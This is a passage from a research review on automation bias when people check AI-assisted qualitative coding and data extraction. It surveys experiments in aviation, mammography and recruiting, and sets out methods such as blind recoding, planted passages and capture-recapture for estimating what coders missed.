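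Missed items were still the most common error under both methods. Someone who checked only the facts in the AI-assisted tables would have found almost all of them correct, but the tables lacked a correct entry for about a tenth of what belonged in them. People who worked without the AI missed slightly more, so the omissions can't all be attributed to its use.

These figures describe the finished tables, so they don't measure how many gaps Claude left or what share of them the verifiers filled. An earlier version, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the standard for comparison as "enhanced human data extraction". If that was the standard, a fact that every human reader overlooked would not count as missing.

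Data extraction is also easier to verify than coding. Reviewers use a structured form with a place for each fact. If the model doesn't find the patients' average age, the verifier sees an empty field and knows what to search for, so the omission is nearly as visible as a wrong entry. If the model misses a code in a transcript, such as "feels she does not matter", there is no empty field to show the verifier that something is missing.

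The models in this comparison are old, and newer ones probably leave fewer gaps. No follow-up from 2026 seems to have reported missed items separately. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a study plan published in June. The researchers will compare data extraction by two people with extraction by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that one person verifies, using 100 trials of treatments for children. The study will test a newer model but won't settle the question of omissions, because the researchers will count missed facts and wrongly copied ones together. They will also check only the items on which the two methods disagree, so a fact that both methods miss will count as agreement.

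### How often people caught the errors

Only the emissions experiment directly measured how often people caught a wrong suggestion. The estimates for names and grammatical tags come from the published totals and rely on the assumptions already described.

| Study | What was wrong or missing | How often people caught it | Baseline without suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Four of seven suggested values wrong | 82% of misspelt numbers, about 77% of values from the wrong year or scope, 31% of errors about the rules | None |
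| Greinacher and Horn, 50% recall | Half of the names, most of them unmarked | About 75% (estimate) | Same people got 84% of all names right |
| Fort and Sagot, poor program | About 96 wrong tags | About 75% (estimate), leaving 22 and 25 errors | Same people made 10 and 28 errors by hand |
| Fort and Sagot, good program | About 18 wrong tags | About 50% and 20% (estimates), leaving 9 and 15 errors | Same people made 8 and 30 errors by hand |
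| Lingren and colleagues | Clinical terms, wrong or unmarked | No separate figure | No significant difference in performance |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | Facts from medical studies, mostly missing | No separate figure; final recall 89.4% | Recall of 86.5% |

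## How large is the effect in other work where people check machines?

The annotation studies mostly give one score for a whole text, so they allow only a rough estimate of the effect on items the machine missed. Researchers in aviation and medicine have more often planted machine errors, or picked cases where the machine failed, and scored people specifically on those errors. Some of the effects they found are much larger than any in the annotation studies.

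These studies are more relevant to coding when the task is similar. A coder searches a long text for something that could be anywhere in it. Reading a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is fairly similar, since the reader has to search the whole image and usually finds nothing. Watching gauges is less similar, and judging a job application involves little searching.

### Flight events that the aid missed

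Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond.

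Half the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It was correct on 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Six events that the aid missed | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
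| Six wrong instructions | 3.92 followed (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Both groups faced the same six unannounced events, so the 38-point difference is an unusually clean measure of omission errors. On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

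Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. The published abstract emphasizes that people without the aid did better, which is true of the events the aid missed. Which group does better overall depends on how often the aid fails. Students with the aid did about 13 percentage points better on events it handled correctly and about 38 points worse on events it missed. If an aid gave no wrong instructions and people behaved the same way, its advantage would disappear once it missed about a quarter of the events. This estimate is rough because the researchers counted any response to the six missed events as a detection but required a correct response to the other 88, and because people would probably watch a worse aid more closely.

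Students with the aid followed the target no better than those without it, and both groups rated their effort about the same. Any attention the aid freed did not measurably improve their other work. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which is consistent with social loafing. But this is a correlation among 39 people who answered after the task, and some may have based their answers on errors they had noticed.

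The 41% figure is probably too high for coding, because the students couldn't go back to an event they had missed. But a remark about a receptionist is harder to recognize than a gauge in the red, which could raise it.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). The person reading the mammogram then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

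The study used 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. Among the cancer cases, the software had marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 other readers later saw them without the marks.

| Case | Right decisions with marks | Right decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
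| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The difference was largest for cancers on images with no marks at all. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images, judging by what experienced readers said when they knew where to look. Excluding those six, readers called back 33% of the women with unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

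Some of this gap may not be due to the marks. Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers at random, because they decided to test a second group only after seeing the first group's surprisingly poor results. Twelve of the 20 readers in the first group were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in the second. The second group also called back more women in every category, including those without cancer.

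If those readers were simply more willing to call women back, their 9-point lead on correctly marked cancers is a rough estimate of how much this added to their other leads. Subtracting it leaves a lead of 16 points on unmarked cancers, or 12 without the six invisible ones, and only 4 points on cancers marked in the wrong place. This may subtract too much, since the 9-point lead could be due to chance.

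The readers with the software had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about three in ten cancers. In this study it missed two in three, and nobody told them. Only ten returned the final questionnaire, of whom four thought the software had missed the same share as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. A coder might likewise be pleased with a model that marks fewer passages in her transcripts, and not realize that it is missing more.

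The earlier trial, with 50 readers and 180 cases, found no significant effect of the software on how many cancers readers caught or how many healthy women they correctly cleared. Those averages did not show a problem with unmarked cancers.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching too soon when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something odd and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The second explanation resembles the case of the designer who deleted her "background info" code because the model had left the passage unmarked. If coders do this, reading every line won't be enough, because they are discarding passages they have already found.

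In a newer experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues used cameras to track where ten readers looked. The readers came from the NHS national screening service and had a median of 14 years' experience.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, in which readers assessed 60 mammography cases without help and, six weeks later, assessed them again with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

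The readers' eyes moved almost as before. On these cancers, readers fixated 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Changes of about 5% seem too small to explain why readers caught barely half as many cancers. As with the circuit boards, people can apparently look at something and not act on it.

Using the same readers twice avoids the problem of unequal groups, but everyone read without the AI first, so anything else that changed in those six weeks could have contributed. Readers also raised fewer false alarms with the AI on healthy women whom it had wrongly marked, and their right decisions on these women rose from 21% to 39%. In one such case, the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. The AI seems to have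 made readers less willing to call women back, which helped the healthy women and harmed those whose cancer it had missed.

In the earlier formula for joint recall, h is the share of the model's misses that a person still finds. For these readers, it fell from about 0.71 to 0.39. If h fell as much for a coder whose model finds 70 of 100 relevant passages, she would add 12 of the other 30 instead of 21.

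### Wrong ratings and experienced readers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong instead of missing. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions.

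The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
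| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists a lot when the suggestion was wrong but made little difference when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

The study did not include a comparison with radiologists working without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes. The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers is therefore the difference between their accuracy with right suggestions and with wrong ones, not the harm done by wrong suggestions alone. If they would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. The system made 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, so they would have been slightly more accurate overall with it than without it.

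The task resembles choosing a code for a passage the coder has already selected. It provides some evidence about accepting a wrong label, but none about finding a passage the model left out.

Another study, from Milan, found a smaller effect. Radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. The researchers examined how often radiologists changed their decisions after seeing the advice. People who have already decided may be harder to mislead, though the two studies' results could differ for many other reasons.

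These systems marked or rated images, while a model that codes text can also give fluent reasons for its labels. *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when a large language model gave them wrong advice.

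### Does a better AI make people work less?

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a mathematical model of how a better AI could lead people to put in less effort, and tested it on recruiters.

In his model, a person can either accept the AI's answer or make the effort to find the right one. Suppose she minds that effort as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI's answer is 95% likely to be right, she accepts it and is wrong 5% of the time. If it is only 85% likely to be right, she checks and is never wrong. The worse AI leads to better decisions. This result depends heavily on the assumption that checking always produces the right answer.

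Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how each person had scored on mathematics. He gave the recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told them which. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged the 32 that counted. The most accurate recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20.

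These are his estimates after adjusting for recruiters' characteristics:

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Followed the AI | none to follow | 53% | 74% | 85% |

In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the better AI and those with the worse one differed by one percentage point in the accuracy of their decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). He claims in his abstract that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, based on a ten-point score that also took account of how confident they were. On that score, the group with the worse AI was about 0.2 points ahead (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

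Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He also points out that the instructions described the better system as having made "a few mistakes" and the worse one "some mistakes", so recruiters may have responded to the wording as much as to the stated accuracy.

The result for time is stronger, but it doesn't quite show that a better AI makes people less attentive. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer. They didn't open significantly more sections, so they may have spent the extra time weighing their own opinion against the AI's. A coder might similarly read more carefully with a model she knows to be unreliable than with no model, but her work would take 50% longer.

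The recruiters' extra time shrank from 12.5 seconds in the first half of the scored applications to 7.8 in the second, so their extra care partly wore off. Accuracy didn't fall in any group over the hour of work.

### Ignoring good advice

Under-reliance means making too little use of a machine that is right. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did this even with the nearly perfect AI. He had told them it was right more than 99% of the time, and their practice rounds had confirmed it. They still overruled it on about one application in seven, almost always replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

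Collins also notes that recruiters using the 85% AI were right only 74% of the time, although they would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. He concludes that for simple prediction tasks like this one, it would be better to leave the recruiters out. That is reasonable when someone has measured the AI's accuracy and found it higher than people's. Coders seldom have such a measurement, and accepting every label would still leave them with all the model's omissions.

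The reported rate at which recruiters followed the 75% AI, 53%, is puzzlingly low. A recruiter who ignored the AI and was right 72% of the time should still have agreed with it on about 61% of applications, assuming its mistakes and the recruiter's were unrelated. Either recruiters deliberately went against the AI or the figure measures something other than simple agreement, so it's better not to rely on it much.

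Help from a machine can also improve a search. Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening* describes an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that the radiologists also looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which the researchers interpret as a more efficient search.

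This is consistent with the studies of missed cancers. Looking mainly at suspicious areas works well when the AI has marked the right ones, but a cancer it hasn't marked is in the part of the image that readers now look at less.

### Conditions that recur

The largest effects occurred when people had good reason to rely on the machine. The flight aid handled 88% of events correctly, Alberdi's readers knew the software from a trial in which it had done much better, and Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions. But none of these three experiments included a group with a less reliable machine, so we can't tell from them whether reliability caused the errors. The flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh is better evidence because it compared steady with varying reliability. In the emissions experiment, however, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions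 were right or wrong.

Experience with a subject helps people recognize a wrong answer, as it did for Dratsch's most experienced radiologists. It may help less when the AI misses something, because people have to notice the item before they can use what they know. The readers in the eye-tracking study had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed most of the cancers that the AI missed.

Experience doesn't always protect people from wrong advice either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The pilots could check five other indicators, which the researchers had reminded them of beforehand. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Experienced coders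 may likewise be sincere when they say they would always check a model's label, and still fail to do so.

Dell'Acqua reports that the benefit of the 75% AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. The AI raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters. That difference could easily be due to chance, because both estimates are so uncertain.

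Competing tasks may make automation bias worse, but removing them wouldn't necessarily protect a coder who can see the model's labels. The students in the flight simulation had a joystick task that needed constant attention, which fits the finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency occurs when tasks compete. But mammogram readers had only the images to read, and they still missed far more cancers when the software had missed them.

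*Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, reports that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in flight simulations. Another of Skitka's experiments compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. Overall, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, with no significant difference between individuals and pairs. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, which may have limited how much he or she could help. Still, a second coder who sees the same model's labels may not find what the first one missed.

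## How can missed material be detected?

Research teams often have two people code the same text and report how well they agree. This is a weak check if both people started from the same model's labels, because they can agree almost perfectly while missing the same passages. To find those passages, someone has to search the text the model left unmarked, without looking at its labels.

### Near-perfect agreement with a quarter missing

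Suppose 200 passages include 50 that belong under "transport". The model marks 35 of these and wrongly marks 5 others. Two coders see the 40 marks and accept them all. Each then adds three passages that the model missed, but not the same three.

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks it | 40 | 3 |
| Coder A doesn't | 3 | 154 |

The coders agree on 194 of the 200 passages, or 97%. They would agree on many of them by luck, because most passages aren't about transport. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

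κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each coder marked her usual share of passages at random.

- Each coder marks 43 of the 200 passages (21.5%) and leaves 78.5% unmarked.
- By chance, both would mark 0.215 × 0.215 = 4.6% of the passages, and both would leave 0.785 × 0.785 = 61.6% unmarked. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.662.
- Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662) = 0.308 / 0.338, or about 0.91.

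Each coder found only 38 of the 50 relevant passages, even though kappa was 0.91, a value most researchers would be very happy with. Of the 12 passages each coder missed, nine were missed by both. If both coders had accepted the 40 marks and added nothing, kappa would have risen to exactly 1, but 15 passages would have been missing.

Suppose the same two people code without the model. Each finds 40 of the 50 passages and marks nothing wrongly, and their misses are unrelated, so 32 passages are on both lists. Their agreement falls to 92% and kappa to 0.75, but together they miss only two passages. A team that compared kappas would therefore choose coding with the model, even though it misses more passages.

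In *Decoding Instructional Dialogue*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, to code teachers' messages to an AI platform and the platform's replies. To measure agreement with Claude, two researchers reviewed a random sample of 1,000 messages. They coded some independently and checked Claude's labels on others.

| Cohen's kappa | Coding without Claude's labels | Checking Claude's labels |
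|---|---|---|
| Two people, teachers' requests | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Two people, AI replies | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Person and Claude, teachers' requests | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Person and Claude, AI replies | 0.34 | 0.87 |

When the researchers coded independently, they agreed much less about the replies than about the requests. That gap disappeared when they could see Claude's labels. As with the policy experts who saw GPT-4's labels, the suggestions may have been useful reminders or may have drawn both people to the same answer, and kappa can't show which. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers were drawn toward the model's labels, which inflated the models' scores.

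Liu and colleagues also report that over 95% of messages received at least one valid label. This doesn't rule out omissions, because a message with one valid label may lack others that apply. Messages had about two labels on average, and the manual review found only "moderate recall" where several labels applied.

### Coding a sample again without the labels

The most direct test is blind recoding. Someone takes a random sample of passages, including ones the model left unmarked, removes all the labels and codes the sample again. Blind coding can also prevent omissions, but here it is used only to measure them.

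In the transport example, Coder A left 157 passages unmarked, 12 of them relevant. Suppose a colleague recodes 50 of those 157, mixed with some that Coder A did mark so that she can't tell which are which. If she finds four relevant passages among the 50, the estimate for all the unmarked text is 4/50 × 157, or about 13. Coder A's estimated recall is then 38 out of 51, or 75%, close to the true 76%.

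That closeness is partly luck. With four finds in a sample of 50, the number of missed passages could plausibly be from 5 to 27, so her recall could be from 58% to 88%. A sample of this size can show that a coder is missing many passages, but not whether one coder is slightly better than another.

Missed material is harder to detect when a code is rare. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* tests the finished coding on 150 passages drawn at random from the whole collection of emails. This test can reveal omissions, whereas the paper's audit of marked passages could reveal only wrong labels. But a code that belongs on one passage in a hundred would appear only once or twice among the 150, so the researchers added some of the audited passages to their estimates for rare codes. The added passages help to measure wrong labels, but the model had marked all of them, so the evidence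 about omissions still comes from the original 150.

The person who recodes will also miss things. If she finds only 80% of the relevant passages in the sample, the estimate will be about a fifth too low. Some of the passages she adds will be ones the original coder saw and judged differently, which is a serious problem when two people coding independently agree as little as they did on the AI replies. It helps if she and the original coder then discuss the disputed passages and decide which belong under the code.

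Checkers may be drawn toward the model's answer if they see it before settling on their own. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* acknowledges that this may have happened in its audit, where the researcher read the model's reasons for each label. Checkers can avoid this problem by recording their own answers before looking at the model's.

For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) used models to split files that instruct AI programming tools into 341,852 statements. The models labelled each statement by its subject and by whether it was a description, a rule or a reference to something else. Zarzycki coded 60 statements himself and recorded his answers before he saw the models' labels. He changed his mind about seven of them afterwards, but he scored only his original answers. Scoring the revised answers could have counted some of the models' influence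 on him as agreement.

With references left out, the human coder and the models agreed on whether a statement was a description or a rule for 82–83% of the statements, but on its broad subject area for only 43–50% and its specific subject for 32–37%. When he checked the short description of the subject that a model had written for each statement, he accepted 95% of them. The two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable, because accepting a description in free wording is easier than independently choosing the same one of 57 categories. Still, a team that had only the 95% figure would think agreement was much higher than the independent coding showed.

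The two larger models agreed with each other (kappa 0.76 to 0.89, depending on what they were coding) far more than either agreed with Zarzycki. He concludes that agreement among models is only limited evidence that their categories match a human interpretation. Since all the models came from the same company, they may also miss the same material, much like two coders who start from the same labels.

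Even this careful procedure couldn't reveal every kind of omission. Zarzycki drew the 60 statements from those a model had already extracted, so an instruction that the model had skipped when it split up the files could not appear in the sample. To find such gaps, he would have had to start from random passages of the original files. Omissions were easier to detect at the next stage, where the model had a fixed list of statements to label. In 75 files it left some of them out of its answers. Anyone can find these omissions by comparing the answers with the list, but there is no such list of what a coder should have marked in a transcript.

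### Passages with known codes

A team can create a partial list by planting passages whose codes it already knows. The researchers in the flight simulation and the circuit-board experiment similarly planted machine errors. In an interview study, the team could adapt a few relevant passages from an earlier project, insert them into the transcripts and count how many the coder marks. The team would have to keep a record of the planted passages and delete them before the analysis.

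A planted passage tests for omissions only if the coder sees no label on it. If the model codes first, it will label some of the planted passages, and the team can set those aside and count only the ones it missed. Deleting the model's labels from the others would give a larger test, but it would also make the model look worse than it is, and a coder who noticed might start reading more carefully than usual.

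The planted passages also have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones, unlike the easy test questions in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. A coder who finds every planted complaint about buses may still overlook something subtler, such as the receptionist's laugh.

Detecting a decline in thoroughness takes many planted passages. Suppose a coder finds nine of ten in the first half of her work and six of ten in the second. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time if her thoroughness hadn't changed. If she found 36 of 40 and then 24 of 40, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Few teams would want to hide 80 invented passages in thirty transcripts, so most would probably have to pool the results of several coders.

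A team can also measure thoroughness without using invented text. Several people carefully code two or three real transcripts at the start and agree on what is in them. The team then gives these transcripts, without any human labels, to a coder who hasn't read them, placing one early in her pile and the rest late. How much of the agreed content she finds in each transcript is a direct measure of her thoroughness, though a rough one with so few transcripts.

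### Comparing early and late work

If the transcripts are shuffled before coding starts, a clear drop in the number of marked passages per page is a warning sign that the coder may be reading less, and it can be spotted without recoding anything. If coders instead read interviews in the order they took place, the number may also drop because the last ones contain less relevant material or because the interviewer began to ask different questions. Shuffling removes this difference on average. Even then, a drop isn't proof that the coder is reading less, because saturation can have the same effect.

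A team that has already finished coding can still shuffle the transcripts and have them read again. For example, it can take five transcripts that the coder read early and five that she read late, remove the labels, and give them in random order to a second reader who doesn't know which are which. The order should be random because the second reader may get tired too. If she read all the early transcripts first, her own loss of thoroughness would hide some of the coder's.

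Suppose the second reader finds 40 relevant passages in each set of five transcripts, and the coder had marked 34 of those in the early set but only 26 in the late set. The share she marked fell from 85% to 65%. The team now knows that the late transcripts need another reading, which may be all it needs to know. It can't tell from this comparison whether the coder relied on the model or was tired.

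### What a log can show

Coding software can record how long each page was open and every code a coder adds or removes. Reading times can reveal pages that nobody read. A coder who gets through a 6,000-word transcript in eight minutes, or 750 words a minute, can't have read it closely. A normal time is much less informative, as the circuit-board experiment showed. A coder who knows she is being timed can also leave the page open without reading it.

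The codes a coder adds without a suggestion show more directly whether she is catching what the model missed. In the transport example, a log would show that Coder A accepted 40 marks and added 3. The 3 means little alone, because a coder working with an excellent model would also have little to add. But if a coder added twelve codes of her own in the first ten transcripts and two in the last ten, while the model marked about as many passages in each set, someone should reread a few of the later transcripts. The drop could still be due to saturation, or the model may have missed less in the later transcripts.

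Logs take almost no effort to collect once the software keeps them, so they are probably best used to choose which material to recode blind in the limited hours available.

### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture is a method for counting animals that can also estimate the number of missed passages. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then catches some more. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. With two coders, each one's list of relevant passages is a catch. If they find n₁ and n₂ passages, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

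N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but they are far from independent when both coders saw the same labels. In the transport example, each coder has 38 relevant passages, and 35 are on both lists because the model supplied them. The estimated total is 38 × 38 / 35, or about 41. The coders found 41 between them, so they appear to have found everything, even though they missed nine passages.

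The obvious repair is to leave out everything the model marked and use only the passages the coders found unaided. Each found three, with none in common, so the formula would divide by zero. Douglas Chapman's version of the formula avoids this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

This gives (3 + 1)(3 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 15, which happens to be the true number of relevant passages that the model left unmarked. But the estimate is not very reliable. If a single passage had been on both lists, it would have dropped to 7. An overlap of zero is also compatible with very different totals. Two independent searches that find three passages each would have no overlap 18% of the time if there were 8 passages to find, 48% of the time if there were 15, and 79% of the time if there were 40.

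Finding more passages would make the estimate steadier, but it wouldn't solve a second problem, which is that some passages are harder to find than others. Suppose 30 of the 50 relevant passages are routine and 20 are odd. Two people code without any labels, and each finds 27 of the routine passages and 6 of the odd ones. If they work independently, they will have about 24 routine passages and 2 odd ones in common. The estimate is 33 × 33 / 26, or about 42. They have found 40 between them, so they would conclude that about two are missing, when ten actually are.

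Nearly all the missed passages are unusual. Unless each coder tends to miss the passages that the others find, the estimate is better read as a minimum. A team that has found 40 passages and gets an estimate of 42 can be fairly confident that it has missed something, but it shouldn't assume that it has missed only two.

The model's list can also replace one coder's list, provided the other coder hasn't seen it. If the model finds 35 of the 50 passages, the coder finds 40, and 28 are on both lists, the estimated total is 35 × 40 / 28 = 50, which is correct. But if the model and the coder both tend to find the obvious passages, 33 might be on both lists, and the estimate falls to 42.

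### Ideas missing from the codebook

All of these checks depend on people being able to recognize a relevant passage, but in inductive coding, coders may have missed the whole idea. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, propose four measures for this. Their program pools the codes of several human and machine coders, merges those with nearly the same meaning (such as "User Feedback" and "Feedback from User"), and compares each coder with the pool.

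| Measure | What it describes for one coder |
|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the pool she found |
| Overlap | How much of what the others found she also found |
| Novelty | How much she found that nobody else did |
| Divergence | How far the spread of her codes differs from the others' |

Codes carry more weight when more coders found them, and coders who produce a great many codes carry less. A coder with low coverage has missed ideas that others saw, and the merged list shows which ones. For example, if one coder labels the woman's interview "bus service cut" and "long wait last time", and a colleague has both codes plus "feels she does not matter", the list shows the missing code without anyone having to define a correct answer.

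Chen and colleagues tried the measures on 127 messages from an online community for users of a physics program, with four human coders and one model given four sets of instructions. The scores were stable when the researchers repeated the calculation. But they are hard to interpret as measures of thoroughness, because a model that writes hundreds of codes fills much of the pool of codes, which raises its own coverage and lowers everyone else's. The best human coder covered 24%, all four people together covered 47%, and the model covered 60% when it coded message by message. When the researchers told the model to produce an excessive number of codes, its coverage rose to 79%.

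They also had the model code an unrelated, invented conversation. Its coverage fell to 36%, which they reasonably treat as a sign that the measure can detect a coder whose codes don't come from the data. But every individual person who had read the real messages scored even lower. The model's divergence was 76%, compared with 72% to 75% for the human coders, so a person with an unusual perspective could easily be mistaken for a model that had coded the wrong text. The measures seem more useful for comparing similar sets of codes, such as those from one person's early and late batches.

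An idea that every coder overlooked is missing from the pool of codes, so it can't lower anyone's coverage. If three coders all start from the model's codes and none of them thinks of "feels she does not matter", all three can still have excellent coverage. Chen and colleagues warn of this themselves, and say that researchers who rely only on the scores risk automation bias.

*Decoding Instructional Dialogue* describes another way to find gaps in a codebook. The researchers let the model answer "Other", with a short reason, when no existing code fitted. They read every such case and added codes for contexts they hadn't thought of, including homeschooling and after-school programmes. This method catches a missing idea only if the model labels it "Other". If the model labels the woman's "they won't miss me" as "forgetting", the check will miss that passage.

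### When omissions change the findings

A study can still compare groups correctly despite a fair number of omissions if they are spread evenly across the groups. Suppose a team interviews 50 patients who speak the hospital's language at home and 50 who don't, and 20 people in each group describe disrespectful staff. If the model finds only 15 in each group, the study understates the problem but still correctly reports that it is equally common in both.

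Now suppose the model finds 18 in the first group and 10 in the second, perhaps because the second group describes these experiences less directly. A thorough coder who finds 80% of what the model missed brings the totals to about 20 and 18. If she skims and finds only 20%, the totals are about 18 and 12, and the study reports that patients who speak another language at home are less likely to be treated with disrespect. How carefully she reads matters much more here, because only her reading can prevent this false comparison.

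In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) found that models' errors can depend on who is speaking. They used interviews about parents' hopes for their eldest child, held with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and with Bangladeshis living near the camp. According to the 2023 preprint by Ashwin and colleagues, trained sociologists coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews, and the researchers compared these labels with those of ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2. For many of the 19 codes, the models' errors were related to the interviewee's characteristics, such as refugee status, sex or education. Small programs trained only on the sociologists' labels showed this problem for just one code.

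The errors changed some of the results. In the sociologists' coding, refugees were more likely than their neighbours to express low educational ambitions for their children. In ChatGPT's coding, they appeared less likely to do so, though that estimate was not reliable. ChatGPT's coding also suggested that parents more often had low ambitions for sons than for daughters, but the sociologists' coding gave no evidence of this.

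Most of these errors were labels the models should not have given, so the study is better evidence about wrong labels than about missing ones. The models are also long out of date, and they worked from machine translations. ChatGPT found secular hopes about three times as often as religious ones, while the sociologists found secular hopes only 1.2 times as often. Omissions could distort a comparison in the same way, and they would be harder to notice.

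A single recall figure for the whole study won't show such a pattern. In the hospital example, the model finds 28 of 40 relevant interviews, so overall recall is 70%, but it is 90% in one group and 50% in the other. To detect the difference, the team has to draw a separate blind sample from each group. Each sample must also be large enough to give a useful estimate, and 50 unmarked passages with four relevant ones among them are too few.

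## What keeps coders thorough?

Finding missed passages takes a second reading, so a team would rather prevent misses. Researchers have tested several ways to make people rely less on an AI, mostly in online experiments where every question came with an AI's answer. These experiments are therefore better evidence about wrong labels than about missing ones. They also lasted only minutes, so they are weak evidence about effort that falls over weeks.

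### Coding first and seeing the labels later

If a coder finishes coding a transcript before she sees the model's labels, they can't lead her to accept a wrong code or skip a passage the model left unmarked on that first reading. But she may still read less closely because she knows the labels are coming.

In *WhoSaidIt*, a study at the language-learning company Duolingo, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) had annotators label short sentences in many languages with what each revealed about the speaker, such as being a child, a parent or a vegetarian. (This is not the Gao who ran the Yelp study.) The annotators made their own judgments before they saw any model output, because the experiments by Choi and Schroeder had suggested that seeing it earlier would sway them.

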